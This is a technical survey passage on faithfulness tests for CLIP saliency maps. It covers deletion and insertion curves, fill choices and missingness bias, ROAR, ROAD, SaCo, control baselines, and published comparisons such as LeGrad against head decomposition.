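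One reason to stop early or take large steps is to reduce computation. Running deletion and insertion with 100 steps each on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes ten million passes through CLIP's image encoder for each method and choice of text. The text vectors only need to be computed once.

### What to record

Petsiuk et al. recorded the probability of the class. CLIP gives probabilities only relative to a list of texts. Zhao et al. and Bousselham et al. instead recorded zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after each step, and Zhao et al. also checked whether the correct class was among the top five predictions. Another option is to record the cosine similarity between the altered image and the text, which is the score the map is meant to explain.

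Cosine similarity and accuracy can rank regions differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "sheep". Masking one region lowers the scores to 0.22 and 0.20. Masking another lowers "dog" only to 0.26 but raises "sheep" to 0.265. The first region has five times the effect on the "dog" score, but only the second affects accuracy, because masking it changes the predicted label to "sheep".

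The best argument for accuracy is that it ignores changes common to all classes. A photograph with black holes looks less like any ordinary photograph, so its cosine with every text may fall for reasons unrelated to the dog. Accuracy also has a clear lower end, because CLIP gives the same answer for every completely black image and is therefore right on only 0.1% of a balanced test set with 1,000 classes. The cosine between a black image and "a dog" may not be low. One could rescale each cosine curve to run from 1 to 0, but this means dividing by the difference between the original and black images' scores, which may be close to zero.

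Accuracy doesn't change until the model's answer changes. On a single image it can only be 0 or 1, so the curve is smooth only after averaging over many images. Accuracy also depends on how the scores for different texts compare, while most maps explain the score for one text. A map that correctly marks a region as important for "dog" can score worse if the region supports "sheep" even more.

The cosine seems the better match for a map of one text's score. Accuracy suits maps that compare classes, such as those from head decomposition after subtracting the average class map. Reporting both would take little extra computation, since accuracy requires the cosines anyway. Zhao and colleagues use the raw similarity for the IMD values printed beneath their example maps, but accuracy in their ImageNet tables.

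Recording a similarity has some precedent. An object detector outputs labeled boxes and has no single class probability, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses deletion and insertion to measure how similar the detector's output on the masked image is to the original detection.

For captions, Zhao and colleagues record retrieval recall on COCO. The altered image replaces the original, and CLIP matches images to captions in both directions. Recall at 1 is the share of queries whose correct match ranks first, and recall at 5 is the share whose correct match ranks in the top five. Like accuracy, recall depends on the other candidates. A beach photograph in a collection full of beaches may drop in rank after a small fall in cosine similarity that would have made no difference in a more varied collection.

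### From curves to areas

Let P_del(k) and P_ins(k) be the recorded values after k of K steps. Zhao and colleagues define

Deletion = (1/K) Σ_k P_del(k)

Insertion = (1/K) Σ_k P_ins(k)

IMD = Insertion − Deletion

with k running from 1 to K. These "areas" are average heights. A paper may instead integrate over part of the horizontal axis, and an area between 10% and 90% comes out a fifth smaller than the average height unless one divides it by the width of the range. Together with the differences in range and recorded quantity, this makes it unsafe to compare a number in one paper with a number in another, even for the same map of the same model.

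#### Insertion as negative perturbation in reverse

Insertion and negative perturbation are equivalent when they use the same fill and change one patch at a time. Let T_k be the image in which only the k patches with the highest map values are visible and the fill covers the rest. Insertion starts with T₀ and restores the highest-valued patches first, producing T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_N, the original image. Negative perturbation starts with T_N and masks the lowest-valued patches first, producing T_(N−1), T_(N−2) and so on down to T₀. CLIP processes the same N + 1 images in the opposite order, so the two curves are mirror images and have equal areas.

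This requires both tests to use the same fill, steps and recorded quantity, and to break ties between patches in the same way. The fills often differ. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* defines separate mask functions for insertion and deletion. If insertion starts from a blurred image while negative perturbation paints patches black, the images no longer match.

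Insertion and erasure tests also need to cover the same range of visible pixels to be comparable. They do if both use the full range or the same range centred on one half, because erasing 10% to 90% of the pixels, for example, leaves 10% to 90% visible. In the CLIP papers, Zhao and colleagues' insertion covers images with up to half the pixels visible, while Bousselham and colleagues' negative perturbation covers images with between 10% and all of them visible. The two papers' numbers therefore describe partly different images.

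Where the identity holds, a table that reports both insertion and negative perturbation contains the same evidence twice. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes the area between the curves for masking the most relevant features first and masking the least relevant first. Because of the identity, this area is IMD under another name when the test uses one fill and the full range.

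### An example with four patches

An example image with four patches shows how the tests treat redundancy. A and B each show the object, C shows helpful context such as a lawn behind a frisbee, and D is empty. The score starts at 0.1, then rises by 0.6 if A, B or both are visible and by 0.3 if C is visible. The complete image therefore scores 1.0 and the blank image 0.1.

Suppose three maps all rank D last but rank the other patches differently. Because A and B are interchangeable, these are the only three distinct orders that put D last. Each area is an average over five points, including the complete image and the blank image.

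| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion | Insertion curve | Insertion | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| ACBD | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| CABD | 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

ACBD is the best of the three on insertion and the worst on deletion because it ranks the context, C, ahead of the second view of the object, B. In insertion, A and C are enough to reach the full score, so adding B before C would waste a step. In deletion, removing A has no effect while B remains, and ACBD removes C next, so the object stays recognisable until B is removed in the third step.

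Insertion thus favours an order that quickly collects different kinds of evidence, while deletion favours one that removes all of one kind before moving to the next. Which order is more faithful depends on how one defines a patch's effect. Hiding A alone from the complete image has no effect, but showing A alone on the blank image adds 0.6.

Taking the difference of the two areas averages over this disagreement, and here all three orders tie. Averaged over every order of adding the patches, A, B and C each contribute 0.3, so none of the three orders is better supported than another. The orders wouldn't tie if the context were worth 0.2 instead. ABCD would then have an IMD of 0.20, ACBD 0.16 and CABD 0.12. CABD would still score better than ACBD on deletion, and ACBD would still score best of the three on insertion.

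#### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Real maps show a similar trade-off. The method in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computes maps on a grid whose size the user chooses. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, sharper maps did better on deletion, while coarser grids did better on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* attributes this to spread-out maps bringing in more of the relevant secondary information when insertion starts from nothing.

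Zhao and colleagues saw the same split on CLIP. CLIP Surgery, whose values are nearly even over the whole object, did well on insertion but poorly on deletion. They attribute the poor deletion result to its failure to remove the most important pixels in the first steps. Redundancy may also contribute, because small differences between nearly equal values decide which part of the object is removed first, and the scattered pieces that remain may be enough for CLIP to recognise it.

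*Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) both favour deletion over insertion because deletion explores images close to the original, while insertion explores images close to an arbitrary blank. Both tests cover the full range between a complete image and a blank one, so this argument depends on the early steps having the most influence on the score, as *Look at the Variance!* notes they do. The early images are nearly complete in deletion and nearly blank in insertion. This is a fair reason to trust deletion more, but the four patches suggest a reason to keep insertion too, because deletion alone gives little credit for finding the first of two redundant views.

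### What a random order scores

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless map would score. When IMD is computed over the full range with one fill, a meaningless map scores exactly zero on average, whatever the model.

Reversing an order swaps its deletion and insertion areas, because deleting in the order DCBA produces the same images as inserting in the order ABCD. ABCD has a deletion area of 0.52 and an insertion area of 0.70, so its IMD is 0.18, and the IMD of DCBA is −0.18. Every order has a reverse, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either one, so their IMDs cancel on average.

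The separate deletion and insertion areas have no such fixed point. In the four-patch image, a random order averages 0.65 on both, but that number would change with another model or image. In *Look at the Variance!*, a random baseline's insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet images range from 0.115 to 0.233 across four networks. Two established methods, one based on gradients and one on hiding small areas in turn, scored below the random baseline on three of the four. Without the baseline, readers could have seen that these scores were low but not that they were worse than random.

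Stopping early also shifts the IMD of a random order away from zero. After k of N steps, deletion has left N − k patches visible and insertion has restored only k. As long as k is below half of N, CLIP sees more of the image during deletion than during insertion. If CLIP does better on average when it sees more, a random order gets a higher deletion area than insertion area, and its IMD is negative.

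If the test on the four-patch image stops after two patches, each score is the average of the first three points. A random order then gets about 0.44 on insertion and 0.89 on deletion, for an IMD of −0.45. All three orders in the table get −0.30, which is clearly better than chance, but someone who took zero as the chance level would conclude that they were worse than chance.

This affects the ImageNet results of Zhao and colleagues, whose test stops at half the pixels. Several of the maps they compare have negative IMDs, and their table has no row for a random order, so readers can't tell from it which of those maps beat chance. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 0 with nothing visible to 0.7 with everything visible, a random order would average 0.175 on insertion and 0.525 on deletion, for an IMD of −0.35. This is a rough estimate, because CLIP's real curve for random masking may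 not be straight, and the true chance level could be some way from this figure. The chance level also depends on the recorded quantity, so it differs between top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Methods can still be ranked within a single column, because they all share the same chance level.

### What the area rewards

A full deletion test always removes everything, so the output always falls by the same total, from the score of the original image to the score of the blank. The order determines only when the falls happen. If the output drops by d_k at step k, then averaging over all K + 1 points gives

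Deletion = f₀ − Σ_k d_k (K + 1 − k)/(K + 1)

Each drop is weighted by the fraction of points from that step onwards. For ABCD, the drop of 0.6 at the second step has a weight of 3/5 and the drop of 0.3 at the third has a weight of 2/5, so the area is 1.0 − 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.52. With 196 patches, the weight is about 0.995 at the first step, 0.50 at the 98th and 0.005 at the last.

The test mainly measures whether a map ranks the few patches CLIP needs at the top. A map that does this will score well even if the rest of its order is arbitrary. Some researchers give early changes even more weight, and DFKI's catalogue includes a variant of the area between the curves that does this. A test that stops halfway gives later changes no weight at all.

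The formula does not include the map's values. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* explicitly treats the heat map as a function that ranks pixels. A perturbation test therefore checks how the map orders pixels, but not the magnitudes it assigns them.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) note in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that the 2021 Chefer method often gives some positive relevance to the background and to objects of other classes. As long as these values stay below those on the target object, positive perturbation still removes the object first and doesn't detect the extra relevance. The order in which the background is then removed matters little, because accuracy is already low. A map that gives slight relevance to the whole lawn can therefore score as well as one that gives it none. For this reason they call perturbation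 tests "a crude indicator".

They joined each of 5,000 ImageNet images to a picture of a zebra, then explained the original label with the 2021 Chefer method and with their own variant, which keeps negative gradients. The models were vision transformers trained as classifiers, not CLIP. The two methods scored almost the same on positive perturbation, but the variant was clearly better on negative perturbation because it gave the zebra negative values, so the test masked the zebra first. This made the original class easier to recognise, and accuracy rose at the start of the test.

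The added zebra gives an advantage to maps with negative values, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their variant works poorly on photographs with a single class unless they add another. But the result shows that negative perturbation is sensitive to the bottom of the ranking, where positive perturbation can measure almost nothing. Clipped maps don't get this gain because the patches at the bottom of their ranking are tied, so the tester has no reason to mask the rival first.

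## How a perturbation test goes wrong and how to check it

When a tester hides the frisbee and CLIP's score falls, the fall may come partly from losing the frisbee and partly from the hole in the picture. CLIP learned from ordinary photographs, few of which have a black square in the middle. The damage from a hole depends on its fill and shape, and different maps hide areas of different shapes. This uneven damage can change how the maps rank, so a map may come first because its holes are more disruptive.

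### What to put in the hole

Black is a common fill, usually written in code as zero. This causes some confusion, because zero means black only if it is set before the encoder normalises colours, and an average colour if it is set afterwards.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that black squares can badly mislead a convolutional network, an effect they call missingness bias. As they blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These answers fit a picture full of black squares, so the fill had added evidence of its own. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's new answers mostly had little to do with the original content. The network also changed its answers quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first.

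No colour tested was neutral. The dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel all gave results close to those for black. Filling a region with its own mean colour can also hide too little, since a patch of lawn, for example, stays green. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring image segments and found that each segment's own mean hid less from the model than a single colour did, especially when the segments were small.

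Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, prefer to fill removed regions with a blurred copy of the image because it avoids the sharp artificial edges of a uniform colour. Blurring reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet, but they could still roughly identify completely blurred photographs, so a deletion test with this fill may never remove all the evidence. Englebert and colleagues admit that blurring still leaves unnatural images and conclude that looking at the map remains the gold standard. That seems the wrong remedy, since it replaces a flawed test of faithfulness with a judgement of plausibility.

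Inpainting estimates the hidden pixels from their surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple version to avoid visual artefacts. Simple inpainting can make small gaps almost invisible, but it fills large ones with a smooth smear. A generative model would fill them more realistically, but it might well paint a hidden frisbee back in if the rest of the photograph shows a dog leaping with its mouth open.

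A vision transformer doesn't need a fill for hidden patches, because the tester can delete their tokens just before the first attention layer while the remaining tokens keep their original positions. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it kept its predictions much longer than the ResNet, and when its answer did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Painting patches black also harmed the transformer less than the ResNet, though more than dropping tokens did. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) had already found that with half the image zeroed out in patches, the transformer DeiT-S still reached 70% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 of similar size reached 0.1%.

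*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) treats token dropping as free of missingness bias, which is probably too strong a claim for CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP's vision transformers on complete sets of patches, and when some are dropped, the softmax in every attention head spreads their weight over the remaining tokens. Token dropping also can't remove part of a patch, and it doesn't work on CLIP's convolutional encoders.

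### How CLIP copes with masked images

Segmentation papers disagree about how well CLIP handles masked images. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022) kept one object, blanked out its background, and found that CLIP did not classify the result well. *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration* (2023) reports the same problem and adds that the shape of the masked area interferes with the prediction. However, *Learning to Generate Text-grounded Mask for Open-world Semantic Segmentation* (2022) examined CLIP's scores for masked images with matching texts and concluded that CLIP can handle such images. The papers may disagree partly because they measured different things, since the score for the right text can stay high even when another class scores higher. The early images of an insertion test also resemble an object on a blank background,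 so this problem may affect insertion more than deletion.

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurements, in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. They covered 0% to 100% of each image with grey, in steps of 5%, using five kinds of mask. The table gives the average accuracy over that range as a percentage of accuracy on the unmasked images, for three of OpenAI's original CLIP models.

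| Grey mask | ResNet-50x4 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots 1 to 3 pixels wide | 38.2 | 50.2 | 60.0 |
| Scattered vertical streaks | 32.6 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| Random squares about 22 pixels wide | 48.9 | 57.5 | 64.5 |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| One block growing from the left | 72.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |

The transformers lost less than the convolutional model under every mask, so the advantage that earlier work found in transformer classifiers seems to hold for CLIP too. The random squares are the closest to a patch-perturbation test. For each model, the loss from masking the same area varied widely with the mask's shape, and the single block did the least harm. Dots and streaks were generally the worst, although for ViT-B/16 the bars did as much damage as the streaks. Fine marks touch almost every patch, while a solid block leaves many patches intact. A map that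 ranks scattered pixels highest may therefore get a steep deletion curve partly because the pixels are scattered.

Van Woerden and colleagues had only about 30 test images for each of their 18 vehicle classes, ran each evaluation once, and started from unmasked accuracies of 31% to 35%, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 failed to rank the correct label first once fine, scattered obstructions covered more than 30% of the image.

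*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives some evidence that unfamiliar holes in the image don't cause most of the fall in a deletion test. It compares a standard CLIP with a CLIP trained on masked images. With more than 20% of the image masked, the second model's zero-shot accuracy was only about 0.7% higher. If unfamiliar holes caused most of the fall, training with masks should have helped more. The evidence is indirect, since this training can also change what a model learns from the visible parts. With over 80% masked, a third model, which had also learned to generate images, was more than six times as accurate as the standard CLIP. The late part of a deletion curve may therefore depend heavily on how a model was trained to deal with missing content, which is a reason to give that part less weight.

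### Retraining the model

A more thorough remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, removes a fixed share of the highest-valued pixels from each image, and trains a new network on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the maps score. Because this network has learned from images with holes, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than the unfamiliarity of the holes.

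ROAR doesn't suit a frozen zero-shot model. It requires a new training run for each method and each share of removed pixels, and training CLIP once takes hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. Each pair would also need its own map. Fine-tuning on ImageNet would take less computation, but it would turn CLIP into a supervised classifier. Even with unlimited computing power, the retrained network would differ from the one the maps explain, an objection that Jain and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues themselves. When Jain and colleagues retrained with half the patches removed at random, the ResNet became far more stable, while the transformer with dropped tokens behaved much as before. They conclude that one can test a transformer without retraining it.

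*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a deeper reason for caution about ROAR, using an example image with two pixels. The label depends only on the first. Suppose one network relies on the first pixel and another on the second. An accurate map for the second network marks the second pixel, but removing that pixel still lets a retrained network learn the label from the first, so the map scores badly. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a better average score, even though it is the same for both networks. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the label, and these may not be the pixels the model relies on.

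The retraining test's results also depend on the shape of the removed area. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues found that retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice of pixels used the network. A retrained network can probably infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover a bird's head that is missing entirely. In frozen CLIP models, scattered marks mostly did more harm than a block, so retraining may replace a bias towards speckled maps with a bias towards blurry ones.

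Blurring the maps gave the same result. Song and colleagues smoothed each map without using the model or the image, so the blur couldn't add information about the model. Accuracy still fell further with the blurred maps in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better score.

### When the hole keeps its shape

If a map outlines a dog precisely and the tester blacks out that area, the picture has a dog-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape of such holes reveals about the object. They trained a network to name the objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from the black-and-white masks alone. For one kind of map, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

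Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the information about the class in the filled image beyond what the mask reveals. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term can cancel the second, but only if the mask can't be recovered from the filled image. When the fill is a single fixed colour, a network can easily recover the mask, so the third term is close to zero and class information still leaks through the mask's shape.

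CLIP hasn't learned to decode masks in this way, so the leak should be smaller without retraining. But its training images probably include many silhouettes. If a precise map is used to remove a dog, the dog-shaped hole may keep the score for "dog" high, and the map would be rated worse because of its precision.

Rong and colleagues' method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When missing pixels are next to each other, it solves the equations for their values together. It also adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages.

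On CIFAR-10, this fill also made the tests agree much more closely. Without retraining, the correlation between the rankings of eight explanation methods under positive and negative perturbation rose from 0.01 with a fixed colour to 0.58 with the new fill. Retraining also changed the rankings less. For positive perturbation, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cut the time to test one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

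That makes ROAD practical for CLIP, but the shape of the removed region still affects the score. Song and colleagues' smoothing improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD's fill may contribute to this, since averaging neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but can do little for the middle of a large hole.

### Telling good maps from random ones

A test of maps should at least score a real map better than a random one. Jain and colleagues found that whether it does can depend on the network and on how patches are removed. They ranked patches with LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. When they blacked out patches for a ResNet-50, its predictions changed no faster with its own LIME maps than with a random order. Maps made for a vision transformer, or for a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, gave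 similar results. When they dropped tokens from the transformer instead, its own maps had the most effect, followed by those of a second transformer, while the ResNet's maps and the random order had little effect.

Wu and colleagues blame the cumulative procedure as well. In a standard test, the patches a map ranks last disappear only after all the others have gone, so their individual effect never shows. Their measure, SaCo, short for Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, hides one group of pixels at a time:

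1. Sort the pixels by map value and divide them into K groups of equal size.
2. Add up the map values in each group to get the group's salience.
3. Fill one group with the image's mean colour, record the fall in the predicted class's probability, restore the group, and go on to the next.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more salience has at least as large an effect, add the difference in salience to the total. Otherwise subtract it.
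5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

SaCo lies between −1 and 1, and a random map gets about 0 on average. Suppose the frisbee, the dog's head and the lawn have salience 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and hiding them lowers the output by 0.046, 0.050 and 0.002. The frisbee and the head are in the wrong order, so their salience difference, 0.5, is subtracted. The other two pairs are in the right order, so their differences, 0.8 and 0.3, are added. Dividing the result, 0.6, by the sum of all three differences, 1.6, gives a SaCo of about 0.38. If the effects of the frisbee and the head were swapped, SaCo would be 1.

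The map from the first section that had the right order but misleading gaps would get that perfect score. SaCo uses the sizes of the salience differences but only the order of the effects. It therefore penalises a wrong order more when the salience difference is larger, but it can't detect wrong proportions when the order is right.

#### Results on image classifiers

Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, raw attention, Rollout and both of Chefer's methods, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used three vision transformers, ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, which classified images into fixed lists of classes. None was a CLIP model, so a ranking of methods on them may not carry over to CLIP.

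SaCo's rank correlations with four older measures, all based on cumulative removal, were between 0.18 and 0.22, while the older measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. This shows that SaCo measures something different, but not that it measures faithfulness better. The older measures could agree with one another because they share a flaw.

The random map's results are stronger evidence. It scored near zero on SaCo for all three datasets, but on the older measures it did about as well as several real methods and sometimes beat Chefer's 2020 method. In one ImageNet example, hiding the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by Chefer's method, by raw attention or at random.

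Wu and colleagues suspect that unnatural images cause these steep falls. Their random map probably makes the problem worse because it gives every pixel its own random value, so hiding 10% of the pixels alters about 26 pixels in each 16 by 16 patch and leaves hardly any patch intact. Random attribution may succeed partly because it ranks pixels individually, and a random order of whole patches might have done less well.

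Among the real methods on ImageNet, Chefer's 2021 method got the highest SaCo, 0.456 with ten groups. Raw attention from the last layer got 0.184. Combining the layers raised that to 0.245, and weighting the last layer by gradients instead raised it to 0.378. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT, which combines attention with gradients, ranked sixth of the ten methods with five groups and second with twenty, almost level with Chefer's 2021 method.

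#### SaCo needs a fill too

SaCo reduces the fill problem but doesn't eliminate it. With ten groups, each perturbation leaves 90% of the image intact, so the result looks much more like a photograph than the images late in a deletion test. But the mean colour is still only one possible fill, and another could reverse which of two groups has the larger effect. The groups also may have different shapes despite having the same area, so replacing a scattered group may do more damage than replacing a compact one.

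Hiding groups one at a time also misses redundancy. In the four-patch image from the previous section, A and B each show the object, C shows helpful context and D is empty. Hiding A or B alone doesn't change the model's score, because the other still shows the object, while hiding C lowers it by 0.3. With map values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 assigned in order, CABD gets a SaCo of 1.0, ACBD gets 0.8 and ABCD gets 0.4, although insertion minus deletion is the same for all three. SaCo is best used alongside a cumulative test because it can give the highest score to a map that ranks context above the object.

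### Four replacements on one model

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the same deletion test with four kinds of replacement. They used 116 breast MRI scans and a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The first two replacements, "black" and "white", were values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, well outside the range of the scans. The third was each scan's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, blocks attention to the hidden patches, which removes them from the computation. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better.

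| Map | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, all five rows lie within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than chance. With attention masking, the best maps beat the random order by 0.176. The maps were the same in every column, so the black fill had nearly erased the difference between a good map and a random order. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the order of the two best maps also depends on the replacement, but this is less convincing than the gap from the random row because the differences between those two maps are tiny and the 95% intervals overlap.

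They also say that the size of the hidden regions and the choice between the predicted and the true class can change the outcome, but they didn't vary either. Better evidence about size comes from SaCo, which depends on the number of groups, and from Jain and colleagues, who found that missingness bias on a ResNet shrinks when the patches are very large.

Poolpol and colleagues did vary whether a map was specific to one class. They averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients, so that it no longer favoured any of them. With attention masking, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. Last-layer attention, which doesn't depend on the class, scored 0.407. Some of the gradient methods' lead over plain attention therefore comes from using the target class. The same probably holds on CLIP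 when a test compares raw attention with methods that use the text.

The model was right on only 57% of the scans. A map can be faithful to a poor model, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test. But results from one medical classifier are weak evidence for preferring any method on CLIP.

### Controls

Most of these faults show up if the tester runs a few extra maps through the same procedure.

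| Control | How to make it | Symptom it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Rank the patches at random, several times per image | The real map does no better than chance, or the fill is so harsh that every order looks good |
| Centred blob | Use values that decline smoothly from the middle of the image | The score comes from photographers' habit of centring the subject |
| Edge map | Run an edge detector on the image | The score comes from marking outlines and texture, which needs no model |
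| Shuffled weights | Shuffle the image encoder's weights, compute the map, and test it on the intact CLIP | The map reflects the image and the method's formula more than what CLIP learned |
| Wrong text | Compute the map for "a bicycle" and record the output for "a frisbee" | The map marks whatever stands out, whatever the text |
| Two fills | Repeat the whole test with a second fill | The ranking of the maps comes from the fill |
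| Intervals over images | Resample the images and recompute the difference between two maps | Another sample of images could reverse the lead |

The random order should use the same units as the real map. If the test ranks whole patches, the control should shuffle whole patches, because perturbing random pixels damages the image differently. A closer control is the same method's map for a different photograph, which has a typical shape but the wrong content. If that map scores nearly as well as the right one, the score comes mostly from the map's shape.

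A good score for the blob or the edge map doesn't prove that the real map is unfaithful, because CLIP may rely on the middle of the picture when the dog is there. It is more useful to report how much better the real map scores than the control, preferably with a separate result for photographs with the subject off-centre. Song and colleagues included an edge detector among their baselines for similar reasons.

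Shuffling the weights changes a model so severely that most methods should produce a different map. Jain and colleagues' comparison with maps from other trained networks is harder to pass. For CLIP, one could take the map from a model with the same architecture but different training data and test it on the original model. If it scored nearly as well as the original model's own map, that would suggest that the original map shows what any such model would use. For the wrong text, naming another object in the same photograph is a more demanding control than naming an absent one, because a map that merely finds objects will mark both.

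The two fills should have different weaknesses. Dropping tokens adds no colours or edges but changes how attention divides its weight, while neighbour averaging keeps every token but can leave traces of the surroundings. If a map ranks first under both fills, the choice of fill probably doesn't explain its lead. If the rankings differ, the test hasn't settled which map is better, and choosing the fill that favours one's own method would make the test worthless.

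When comparing two maps, the tester should compute a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same images. Some images are easy to recognise under any mask, which affects both maps' scores alike, so separate intervals can overlap even when one map scores better on nearly every image. To get the interval for the difference, the tester can repeatedly resample whole images and recalculate the difference from the recorded curves, without running CLIP again.

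## What perturbation tests have found on CLIP

Three groups have used perturbation to test explanation methods they designed for CLIP, and each found its own method best or nearly best. A fourth group, which had no method of its own, compared eleven maps but included almost none of those in the other tests. None of the first three groups used a random order as a baseline.

### LeGrad on OpenCLIP and SigLIP

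Bousselham and colleagues compared LeGrad with six other maps on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using four sizes of OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B. They erased 0% to 90% of the pixels and recorded zero-shot accuracy, but they don't say what replaced the erased pixels. They repeated the test on SigLIP-B/16, a relative of CLIP that pools the patch tokens with a learned attention layer instead of using a class token. Each cell below gives the positive area (lower is better) and then the negative area (higher is better), both as percentages for maps of the predicted class.

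| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 | SigLIP-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.03 / 44.36 | 29.46 / 40.46 | 32.91 / 49.37 | 48.72 / 38.44 | 25.74 / 47.81 |
| Raw attention | 20.23 / 46.97 | 23.49 / 47.14 | 29.25 / 54.42 | 31.25 / 56.56 | 25.85 / 44.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.52 / 32.01 | 23.81 / 45.24 | 40.98 / 45.26 | 57.53 / 40.06 | 35.10 / 41.25 |
| AttentionCAM | 34.28 / 39.56 | 31.18 / 45.81 | 36.72 / 51.62 | 39.28 / 54.68 | 45.01 / 45.62 |
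| Chefer 2021 (CheferCAM) | 18.66 / 47.91 | 20.67 / 49.69 | 26.17 / 56.55 | 29.21 / 57.95 | 22.35 / 47.12 |
| Head decomposition ("TextSpan") | 15.10 / 50.92 | 16.77 / 53.17 | 20.07 / 60.14 | 21.96 / 63.32 | not tested |
| LeGrad | 15.06 / 50.24 | 15.98 / 53.11 | 19.30 / 60.02 | 21.33 / 62.62 | 18.48 / 50.08 |

LeGrad and head decomposition are nearly tied on OpenCLIP, with every gap under 0.8 points. At every model size, LeGrad has the lower positive area and head decomposition has the higher negative area. Bousselham and colleagues describe LeGrad as slightly better on the negative test, but their table shows the reverse for OpenCLIP. They have little reason to favor a method that competes with their own, so head decomposition's strong result is fairly easy to trust.

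The table has no random baseline, but the maps can still be compared with chance. Both tests start from the complete image and erase the same share of it, so a random order would get the same area on both, on average. A map whose positive area exceeds its negative area has therefore done worse than chance. Grad-CAM did worse than chance on ViT-B/16, as did both Grad-CAM and Rollout on ViT-bigG/14. AttentionCAM on SigLIP is almost exactly at chance.

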